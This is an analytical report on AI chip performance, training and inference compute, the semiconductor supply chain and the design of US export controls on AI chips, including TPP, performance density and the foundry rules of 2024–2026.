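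The gaming card's figure shrinks much further. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* explains that a large part of its increase over the previous card comes from 4-bit numbers, and that the RTX 5090 is only 27% faster like for like. The rest of the conversion can be done using HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, a third-party list. The speed halves without sparsity, halves again going from 4 bits to 8, again from 8 bits to 16, and once more when running totals are kept in 32 bits, which is more accurate. This leaves 209.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the advertised figure.

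Comparisons between AI chips need the same caution. Nvidia advertises Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that compares 4-bit operations on the new chip with 8-bit operations on the old one. When both use 8-bit numbers, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast. It also draws up to twice as much power, so its speed per watt is only about 25% higher.

All speeds in the table are dense speeds. Rubin is Nvidia's newest AI chip, and Nvidia lists it as available. Grace is a server CPU that Nvidia sells with its AI chips. Grace's memory figures come from Nvidia's specification for a unit with one Grace and two AI chips. A dash means these specifications give no separate figure.

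| | Rubin (AI chip) | H100 (AI chip) | RTX 5090 (gaming card) | Grace (server CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 4,000 | 989 | 210 | – |
| Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 17,500 | 1,979 | 419 | – |
| Memory | 288 GB | 80 GB | 32 GB | up to 480 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 19.2 | 3.35 | 1.79 | up to 0.51 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth, both directions, GB per second | 3,000 | 900 | 128 (PCIe only) | 900 (to AI chips) |
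| Maximum power, watts | – | 700 | 575 | – |

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has more than half the H100's memory bandwidth and needs nearly as much power. But the H100 has two and a half times as much memory, almost five times the 16-bit speed and a connection to other chips that is seven times as fast. Puget Systems' sales page, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, lists multi-GPU technology as "Not Available", and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* lists NVLink support as "No" for the next card down.

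But the H100 is now old. The gaming card is 19 times slower than Rubin at 16-bit operations, and its connection is 23 times slower. The card is even slower than the A100, an AI chip Nvidia first shipped in 2020, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Grace has six times as much memory as an H100, but that memory supplies data at less than a sixth of the speed. Its fast link is for sending data to AI chips. CSET says CPU makers rarely publish a peak speed for AI arithmetic, so it calculates one by multiplying the number of cores, the cycles per second and the operations each core completes per cycle. A CPU similar to Intel's fifth-generation Xeon might have 64 cores, each running at 3 billion cycles per second and completing 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle in a built-in matrix unit. Its peak would be about 197 trillion operations per second, a fifth of the H100's and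 nearly as much as the RTX 5090's.

That is surprisingly close for a general-purpose processor, and it depends entirely on the matrix units. The calculated performance is also a theoretical maximum. CSET points out that the calculation assumes adequate cooling, independent operations and data already inside the core, none of which is easy to achieve.

The type of arithmetic matters just as much when ranking AI chips. At 64 bits, the minimum length counted in the 2006 US formula, Nvidia lists 33 trillion operations per second for Rubin and 34 trillion for the H100, or 67 trillion with the H100's matrix units. A ranking based on those figures would miss four years of progress in AI chips.

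### One training run on different processors

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips for such a run is

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × time)

Suppose the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. One H100 then completes 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer needs about 146,000 of them. At the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assume, the developer needs 195,000. Epoch AI uses figures from Nvidia's chief executive to derive an average price of about $25,000 for this generation of chips. At that price, 146,000 H100s would cost about $3.7 billion. At full power, the chips alone would draw 102 megawatts.

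With the same 40% and the same 100 days, the run would take:

- about 36,000 Rubin chips,
- about 464,000 A100s,
- about 691,000 RTX 5090s, or
- about 736,000 of the 64-core CPUs described above.

The gaming cards would draw almost 400 megawatts, four times as much as the H100s. A developer who accepted less accurate running totals could use half as many gaming cards.

This calculation assumes that every processor achieves 40% of its peak, however many share the work. On that assumption, doing without AI chips looks expensive but possible, because a government that could pay for 146,000 H100s might also manage to buy five times as many less powerful processors. But the percentage of its peak that a processor achieves depends on its memory and its links to other processors.

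Training a model takes much more memory than storing its weights. In a common method, the developer stores about 16 bytes per weight for the weight itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 50 billion weights therefore needs about 800 GB. Holding that takes three Rubin chips, ten H100s or 25 RTX 5090s, not counting memory for intermediate results. The more chips a developer splits the model across, the more often they have to stop and exchange results.

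Replacing each H100 with five gaming cards makes this worse. Each card does a fifth of the arithmetic but, with the usual ways of dividing the work, exchanges almost as much data as the H100 did. Suppose an H100 calculates for 200 milliseconds and then sends 10 GB to other chips. NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, so this takes 22 milliseconds, and the chip spends 90% of its time calculating. The five cards that replace it also need about 200 milliseconds for their shares, but sending 10 GB over PCIe at 64 GB/s takes each card 156 milliseconds, so they calculate only 56% of the time. If the rest of the system performed equally well, the developer would need about 1.1 million cards instead of 691,000. Over a 10-gigabit office network, the exchange would take eight seconds and the cards would be idle 98% of the time.

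These times are illustrative, and good engineers can reduce them by letting the chips calculate while data is on its way, or by having them exchange results less often. H100s also must use a slower network to reach chips in other servers. The loss from poor links therefore varies with the developer's skill as well as the hardware.

The gaming card falls further behind the H100 because its memory is small and its links are slow. Memory bandwidth does not add to the gap. The card has about half the H100's bandwidth but only a fifth of its arithmetic speed, so its arithmetic units are easier to keep supplied with data.

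The CPU has plenty of memory, but 736,000 CPUs would fill 368,000 two-processor servers, which normally communicate over a network. As far as CSET's researchers knew, CPUs were used in AI mainly to run existing models rather than train new ones.

The A100 is a much better substitute than either. It is about a third as fast as the H100, but it also has NVLink, with two-thirds of the bandwidth. AI Safety Fundamentals warned in 2023 that well-resourced states could train advanced models on large numbers of older AI chips. The figures support this warning, since 464,000 A100s with fast links are more practical than 691,000 cards without them.

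### When a smaller or older chip is enough

Inference places different demands on a chip. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read nearly all the model's weights from memory, though some models use only part of them each time, and it performs only about two operations per weight.

A trained model with 50 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 50 GB. When serving a single user, an H100 needs 15 milliseconds per token to read the weights and only about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it produces at most 67 tokens per second and its matrix units are idle almost all the time. A Grace CPU would produce about 10 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. The 8-bit model does not fit on an RTX 5090, but a 4-bit version takes up 25 GB, and the card can run it at up to 72 tokens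 per second. An H100 would run the 4-bit version about twice as fast, but the difference hardly matters for one person.

When a commercial service handles requests from many users at the same time, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. An H100 can serve about 300 users of this model together before arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, which in theory gives nearly 20,000 tokens per second. In practice, memory usually runs out first, because the chip also has to store a processed form of every conversation's text. The matrix units are useful again at this scale, and fast links let several chips share a model that is too big for one.

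According to Nvidia, the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and 43% more memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth could make it up to 43% faster at generating text for a single user. A measure that counts only arithmetic, such as total processing performance (TPP) in the US rules, gives both chips the same score.

CPUs also have some advantages. According to CSET, using a CPU alone avoids the delay of moving data between it and an AI chip, which matters when users expect a quick answer, and programs are easier to write for one processor than for two. Shortages of AI chips have also encouraged buyers to try CPUs. Alibaba Cloud in China has advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia chips with Xeons for some AI applications.

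CSET notes that a country with few AI chips could run its models on CPUs and save the AI chips for training. The performance gap therefore matters much more for training and large services than for running a single copy of a model.

### The gap since 2020

CSET reported in 2020 that AI chips were "tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient" than CPUs for AI. It compared a thousandfold advantage to 26 years of CPU progress, and thought CPUs were becoming less and less useful as AI advanced. People still repeat these figures as if they described current hardware. In 2023, for instance, AI Safety Fundamentals quoted the report when claiming that using older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more.

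Since then, CPU makers have adopted matrix units, one of the main ideas behind AI chips. In peak 16-bit speed, the H100 is now only about five times as fast as a CPU with matrix units. This comparison favours the CPU, since the H100 is from 2022 and few processors come close to their theoretical peak. Rubin is 20 times as fast as the same CPU at 16 bits and about 45 times as fast at 8 bits, assuming the CPU's speed doubles with the shorter numbers. A newer CPU with more cores would narrow both gaps somewhat.

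"Tens of times" is therefore still a fair description of the newest AI chips in 2026, but "thousands" is not, at least when comparing a single chip with a good server CPU. The practical advantage in large-scale training is bigger than these ratios, for the reasons above, but it depends too much on the network and software to be given as a single figure.

The gap in peak arithmetic is also the easiest for CPU makers to reduce. CSET found a few CPUs that had already crossed the performance thresholds in the US rules, and expected more to follow as demand for AI led designers to improve their matrix units. Memory is a more durable difference. Rubin's memory bandwidth is more than 37 times that of Grace, and very few CPUs have HBM, although Intel has sold a series of Xeons that do.

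## Telling AI chips apart by how they are made

HBM also helps regulators look for AI chips in the supply chain, before there is a finished chip whose performance anyone could measure. To put HBM beside a processor, a company has to buy the memory from one of three main suppliers and pay for an unusual kind of packaging. Makers of phones and laptops mostly do neither. Looking for AI chips this way works much better at some steps of production than at others.

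### From design to server

The table follows a chip such as the H100 through its production. Most of the shares are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025.

| Step | Main firms | Concentration | Who else uses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Nvidia's chips supply over 66% of AI computing capacity in use | Nobody, since each design is for one product |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Makers of phones, PCs and some car computers |
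| Fabrication at 5 nanometres and below | TSMC | About 90% | Makers of phones, PCs and some car computers |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all the market between them | Makers of supercomputers and a few server CPUs |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Nearly all | Few others |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and other contract manufacturers | Many firms | Buyers of any kind of server |

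Nvidia and AMD design AI chips to sell, while Google and Amazon work with outside partners to design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI names Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner, and Marvell and Alchip as partners of Amazon's chip subsidiary. These partners also hold the finished chips in stock, so a regulator who searched a factory's order book only for the final user's name could miss these chips.

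A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, the largest, prints circuits on silicon wafers 12 inches across and cuts each wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become processors. One wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000 and yields dozens of usable AI dies. TSMC makes Nvidia's recent chips with its 5-nanometre family of processes and AMD's MI350 with a 3-nanometre process. Apple and Qualcomm buy the same kinds of wafers for phone and laptop chips, while most chips in a car come from older processes.

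BIS treats foundry capacity as interchangeable between AI chips and other chips. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, makes exporters certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. The condition covers capacity for any chip made with a similar or more advanced process, whether or not the chip is for AI.

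HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world market of about $9 billion that quarter, so Micron had a little over a fifth of it and the Korean companies had most of the rest.

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, because HBM needs far more connections than an ordinary circuit board can provide. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through this process. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

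Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and more testing take about eight. A different company from the one that made the dies may do this work, which complicates the foundry rules below.

Finally, contract manufacturers install the chips in servers, often in factories that also build ordinary ones. US regulators don't need to tell these factories apart, because the controls still apply to the chip after it is installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made AI chip under US jurisdiction stays under it when built into a foreign-made board or server.

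### Seven other wafers for every AI wafer

In 2025, the four big designers used over 90% of HBM and CoWoS capacity but only 12% of advanced logic. The industry made roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres for chips finished that year, and the four designers used about 400,000 of them.

These companies spent nearly four times as much on memory as on the silicon for their processors. At Epoch AI's prices, their 400,000 wafers cost $7–8 billion. The HBM market over the corresponding period was $31.6 billion, and their 90% share of it comes to over $28 billion.

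AI chips are easy to separate from other products at the memory and packaging steps. Requiring a licence for every sale of high-bandwidth memory would affect few buyers outside AI, whereas requiring one for every advanced wafer would mostly cover chips for phones and computers. A foundry can recognise an AI chip only if it knows something about the design or the customer, because the manufacturing process alone does not identify it.

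Epoch AI's estimates leave out AI chip designers such as Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and Cambricon, so AI's full share is higher than the published figures at every step. The 12% foundry share is therefore best read as a minimum. The HBM share is measured by value, and newer generations of HBM cost more per gigabyte, so AI's share by volume may be somewhat lower. Epoch AI also infers the number of chips from revenue and assumed prices, though its annual totals agree with several outside estimates.

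CoWoS is only one kind of advanced packaging. Apple's phone processors and some of AMD's desktop CPUs use other kinds, so "over 90% of CoWoS" doesn't mean over 90% of all advanced packaging. A control on all advanced packaging would cover many consumer products. A narrower control would have to specify packaging that joins a processor to HBM.

Controls further upstream, on chipmaking equipment, can hardly be specific to AI, because a lithography machine that prints AI dies can also print phone dies. The chipmaking controls of December 2024 therefore distinguish between recipients as well as between machines. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, one new rule restricts a list of foreign-made machines for the whole of China. A second covers almost all other chipmaking equipment, but only if it is going to factories that BIS has linked to advanced chip production.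 Mondaq concludes that the two rules together touch on virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world, although most sales need no licence.

### The control on memory

BIS's hardware controls for AI concentrated on processors until December 2024, when it began to use the memory bottleneck as well. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put HBM on the control list as a separate item, 3A090.c, which covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS argued that such memory is needed for advanced AI models, which could support powerful cyber operations, assist mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

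Controls on separately sold high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are meant to stop anyone who can make processors, as China can to some extent, from buying the memory that would turn those processors into competitive AI chips. HBM already inside a finished AI chip comes under the controls on the chip.

A memory maker can comply fairly easily. It knows when it is selling HBM, so it only has to check where the product is going and who will receive it. Nobody has to estimate how fast the buyer's processor will be, and the memory in phones and laptops is unaffected. A few sales for scientific supercomputers may need a licence even though they are unrelated to AI. The larger cost is lost sales of HBM, the product BIS meant to control, and much of it falls outside the United States because two of the three suppliers are South Korean.

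Buyers also had time to prepare. BIS issued the rule on 2 December 2024, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December, and the industry had expected a control of this kind. Epoch AI cannot attribute about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.9 billion, to the four big designers. The size of this gap is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling, but some of it may be purchases by other designers or error in the estimates, which are less reliable for single quarters. For 2025 as a whole, the gap was under 10%.

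Buyers can easily anticipate controls on a product that is an easily controlled bottleneck. If a government announces such a control in advance, it should expect the buyers it is targeting to stockpile the product before the control takes effect.

### What a foundry has to find out

Identifying AI chips is harder for a foundry than for a memory maker. The foundry receives a design and an order, and the customer tells it what the chip is for. If the chip exceeds the limits for AI chips, the foundry may need a licence before it can deliver it to the customer.

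In October 2023 BIS told foundries to watch for products that would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits). Such a product probably needed a licence for certain destinations, whatever the customer said about its performance. The foundry had to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers did not settle whether a licence was needed, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for one.

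Requiring both a high transistor count and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was sensible. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion, so a test based on transistors alone would have flagged it. The warning sign did not apply to the M3 Max because it has no HBM.

The test was less good at catching customers who wanted to avoid it. BIS (2025), introducing a stricter rule in January of that year, listed several weaknesses:

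- Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are fast enough to fall under the controls.
- A customer can order dies just below the limit and have another company combine them. Two dies with 49 billion transistors each make a product with 98 billion.
- A foundry that does the packaging itself may have a contract that forbids it to examine the design file.
- Even with the file, it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will be.

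BIS said that the danger was not hypothetical, because it had seen persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the default, and BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff, the presumption applies to logic chips from the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and to any with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Foundries have made such chips since the mid-2010s, and the presumption covers processors for phones, games consoles and driver-assistance systems as well as the H100.

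BIS chose these criteria because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can get the finished product's transistor count from the packager, so it does not have to rely on the customer's claim about the chip's speed.

There were three ways to overcome the presumption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes them:

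1. The designer is approved by BIS or counts as authorised.
2. The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.
3. A packager on BIS's approved list does the packaging and verifies the number.

BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* lists the approved packagers, which include Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung. Six of the 24 packagers on the list in November 2026 were South Korean.

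"Authorised" was meant as a temporary status for designers that BIS had not yet approved. The designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favoured countries (A:1 and A:5 in the regulations). Neither it nor its ultimate parent could be in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It also had to agree to give certain information to the foundry, which must report it to BIS. Until 13 April 2026, a designer could have this status just by meeting these conditions. After that date, it would also have to apply for full approval, and the status would end 180 days after it applied.

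Under the rule, a foundry must check each designer's status, collect information from the authorised ones and send it to BIS. A packager must get onto the approved list and verify transistor counts. A large designer of phone chips can apply for approval once and carry on. According to 이, smaller designers without approval relied mainly on the second and third routes, so a foundry or packager still had to check their harmless chips.

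Exempting most products from a rule that initially covers nearly all modern processors makes the rule complex. BIS conceded in its December 2024 rule that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". But licensing every advanced chip would be far worse for the makers of phones and PCs.

### From checking the chip to checking the designer

BIS changed the system twice in 2026. In April, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that month's deadline to 31 December because designers needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. A company that applies on the last day can keep its authorised status until late June 2027.

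BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours per designer. It also expected 75 more requests for advice, at half an hour each. That much paperwork would be a trivial burden for a company that designs advanced chips, but the estimate leaves out any orders that a foundry holds back while a designer waits for a decision.

A much more restrictive change in November 2026 removed the second and third routes for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, including China and the five that BIS had just added, such as Malaysia and Singapore. It also applies to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. National Law Review advises foundries and packagers to screen their customers again for both location and parent, because a design firm and its parent may be in different countries.

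A new provision also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or packager ships a chip in the presumed category for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

According to 이, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the change to stop Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia from evading the transistor limit by splitting designs so that each chip stayed under it, and then having foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make the chips. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

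The drawback is that some evidence about the chip no longer counts. Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a security-camera processor with 5 billion transistors, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it with a 12-nanometre process. Before November, the foundry or an approved packager could verify the transistor count, and the chip could ship without a licence. Now the start-up needs approval from BIS, since Malaysia is not among the countries whose companies can be authorised. Without that approval, the foundry needs a licence even to send the chips to a camera factory in Germany, and even if everyone involved is sure that the processor is useless for training a large model.

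Holland & Knight single out Israel, which has many chip designers. Companies with headquarters there cannot qualify as authorised either, so the firm expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. The Electronic Times also warns that Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers could lose orders from designers in the affected countries. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so some of this may change.

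The November change makes the rule worse at singling out AI chips. For designers in the affected countries, the rule now depends on whether BIS trusts the company rather than on how many transistors the chip has. The change may still be right if front companies were routinely getting false figures past foundries, since a technical test is of little use when the people supplying the data lie. But the burden on honest designers will then depend largely on how quickly BIS handles applications.

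### What would make AI chips harder to tell apart

HBM separates AI chips from other products mainly because it is expensive and scarce. AMD sold gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019, then went back to cheaper graphics memory. Intel has also used HBM in server CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. If supply grew faster than demand from AI and prices fell, HBM could return to gaming cards or appear in laptops, and a control on the memory would then cover ordinary electronics.

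There is little sign in the figures for 2025 that other industries are buying much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market grew from $6.5 billion in the first quarter to $11.2 billion in the last, and the four big AI chip designers bought nearly all of the year's supply. A regulator could watch their share. If it fell from 90% to 60% because other industries were buying more, licensing every sale would be much harder to justify.

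New packaging suppliers would make it harder to collect information about AI chips. A chip packaged by Intel or Amkor would be as recognisable as one packaged by TSMC, because it would still combine a large processor with HBM. But officials, who can now learn about nearly all such chips from one company, would have to collect the same information from several, some perhaps in countries that do not cooperate. The approved list shows how a government might handle this, as long as most new suppliers have a reason to join it.

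The most serious threat comes from AI processors that need neither HBM nor the packaging that goes with it. Gaming cards already run AI workloads with ordinary graphics memory, and the first chip from Groq, an American company, kept its data in memory on the processor itself. That chip had about 27 billion transistors, so it would have fallen below the 30-billion threshold even though Groq designed it purely for AI.

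Groq's chip held only about 230 megabytes, so a developer would need more than 200 of them just to store the earlier example's model with 50 billion 8-bit weights, which fits on a single H100. That is workable for a company that runs a busy service and wants very fast answers, but it is a poor way to train a large model, because training needs many times as much memory.

For now, a rule that uses high-bandwidth memory to identify AI chips will catch most of the hardware for large-scale training, but it could miss a growing share of the hardware for running finished models. A regulator who wants to cover both also has to keep a performance test for finished chips and use the supply chain to check designers' claims about them.

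## Writing the definition of a controlled chip

The US performance test for finished chips is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, and most of the other rules on AI chips refer back to it. When BIS presumes that a foundry's product is a data-centre AI chip, it presumes that 3A090 covers it. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 control on data centres applies to the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and related items. A few lines of technical text therefore determine the scope of the whole system. BIS first published them in October 2022 and rewrote them a year later. After each version, Nvidia sold chips in China that fell just under the limits.

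### Processing speed combined with fast links

The original text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip came under control if it met both of these conditions:

- Its connections could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, counting both directions but leaving out connections to working memory.
- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, came to at least 4,800.

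Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Only dense speeds count, so exporters must halve any advertised figure that assumes sparsity. If a chip supports several bit lengths, exporters use the one that gives the highest result.

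Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives its score of 4,992. Its NVLink connection carries 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently set both limits with this chip, then two years old, in mind. The newer H100 easily exceeded them. Exporting either chip to China now required a licence, with a presumption of denial.

Combining the two conditions made sense because large-scale training needs both fast chips and fast links. But if a chip is controlled only when it meets both conditions, a designer can avoid the rule by failing either one, and will naturally give up whichever feature customers will miss least.

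Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China with the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100, but cut NVLink to 400 gigabytes per second. The link figures in the table include PCIe because the limit applied to all connections together.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | NVLink plus PCIe, GB per second | Licence for China under the 2022 text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
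| H100 | about 15,800 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 528 | No |

BIS had foreseen that sellers might limit a chip's speed in software, so the control also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore could not have avoided the control by selling ordinary A100s with a software limit that customers could remove.

The slower links were a fairly small handicap for Chinese buyers. In the earlier example, an H100 calculates for 200 milliseconds and then spends 22 milliseconds sending 10 GB to other chips. An H800 needs 50 milliseconds to send the same data, so each step takes 250 milliseconds instead of 222, or about 13% longer. A buyer could make up for that with about 13% more chips. The network between servers was the same for both.

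In its December 2024 technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote that it had used 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days if they all ran continuously. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each H800 therefore averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak.

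That is about what Sastry and colleagues assume for H100s with full-speed links. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Its engineers also had to work around the slower links by reserving about 15% of each chip's processing cores for moving data and arranging the calculations so that most communication happened in the background.

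So DeepSeek had to use engineering time and some computing power to work around the limit on links, but it still trained a strong model. The run is weaker evidence about the largest clusters, because it used only two thousand chips and communication gets harder as the number of chips grows. It also took only about a sixth of the operations that Sastry and colleagues estimate for GPT-4.

The H800 had been a controlled chip for more than a year when DeepSeek published its report. A new definition does not affect chips that customers already have, so a mistake in the old definition can matter for as long as those chips last.

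### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) wrote that it had learned of chips outside the limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 fit that description. BIS removed the test for links from 3A090 and relied on processing power, to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training AI with military applications.

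Exporters had to read the legal text to be sure of this change. When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied in the same document that it "retains this parameter", but the new 3A090 contains no transfer rate. The transfer rate remains in a lower category, 3A991.p, which starts at 150 gigabytes per second or 8 trillion operations per second. Chips in that category need a licence mainly for export to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

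BIS also gave the measure of processing power a name and a clearer formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. This step makes up most of a matrix multiplication. The formula has a 2 in it because datasheets count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

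Calculating the 2022 figure had been harder. For some kinds of processor, exporters had to count 2N − 1 operations for every result based on N inputs, including stored weights. This made one multiply-and-add step, which would be listed as two operations on a datasheet, count as three, or as five if the running total was also an input. Commenters complained that "operation" had no consistent definition, and BIS agreed. It considered writing a guide for practitioners, but after consulting its technical advisory committee it decided to simplify the text instead.

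The second new measure is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the kind that modern factories make. Dies from older factories don't count, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a cheap one to the package.

For the H100, the formulas give a TPP of 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

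The new 3A090 had two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |

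BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer divides the A100 into two chips, each with half the speed and half the area. Each has a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, and a customer could order twice as many. But the A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.0, and the halves fall in the upper tier because they have the same density. Thirds of an A100, with a TPP of 1,664, would too. Quarters would not, because their TPP of 1,248 is below the floor of 1,600. Without some floor, the density test could extend the controls to small, efficient processors for phones and cars.

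The lower tier came with a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing. A seller with a written purchase order could tell BIS about a planned export to China, and BIS and other agencies had 25 calendar days to decide whether they objected. If they didn't, the seller received a confirmation number and could ship. One notice covered all the shipments under the same order. Exports for military users were not eligible. (Processors that nobody designs or markets for data centres had their own, more lenient treatment.)

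A definition of controlled chips must also settle which products containing them are controlled. Under 4A090, a computer needs a licence if even one chip in it exceeds the upper-tier limits. A commenter wanted an exemption for civilian products with a single such chip, but BIS refused because companies could have avoided the control by building chips into larger products. It did agree that 4A090 covers general-purpose computers, and gave DNA sequencing machines as an example of equipment outside that category. Another commenter pointed out that the 2022 definition of an operation was broad enough to cover parts of a router or network switch. BIS replied that it had never intended the rule to control telecommunications equipment.

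### The H20 and its fast memory

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370. That is 15% of the H100's TPP and just over 1% below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400.

With a TPP of 2,370, the H20 would still have required notice to BIS if its performance density had been 3.2 or more. According to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025), the H20 uses the same Hopper architecture as Nvidia's other chips of that generation. If it also has the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, with much of the arithmetic hardware switched off, its density is 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. On a die smaller than about 740 square millimetres, its density would have exceeded 3.2, putting it in the lower tier. The density test therefore gave Nvidia a reason to put a deliberately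 slow processor on a large, expensive die. This raises the production cost per unit of performance but does not keep the chip out of China.

The formulas don't cover memory or the links between chips, and the H20 matches or exceeds the H100 on both. It has 96 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100, and its NVLink runs at the same 900 GB/s. When BIS removed the limit on link speed in response to the H800, it also allowed Nvidia to restore the speed it had cut from that chip.

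The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training. The 100-day run that takes 146,000 H100s would take about 980,000 H20s at the same share of peak speed. But generating text depends more on memory bandwidth. An H20 running the earlier example's model, which has 50 billion 8-bit weights, can generate 80 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 67 on an H100.

The H20 loses this lead when many users share a chip. Its arithmetic speed limits it to about 3,000 tokens per second in total, while an H100 can in theory reach nearly 20,000. On these figures, the H20 is faster until about 44 people are using the model at once. Long conversations would extend its lead, because the chip must read each user's stored text separately, which takes memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic.

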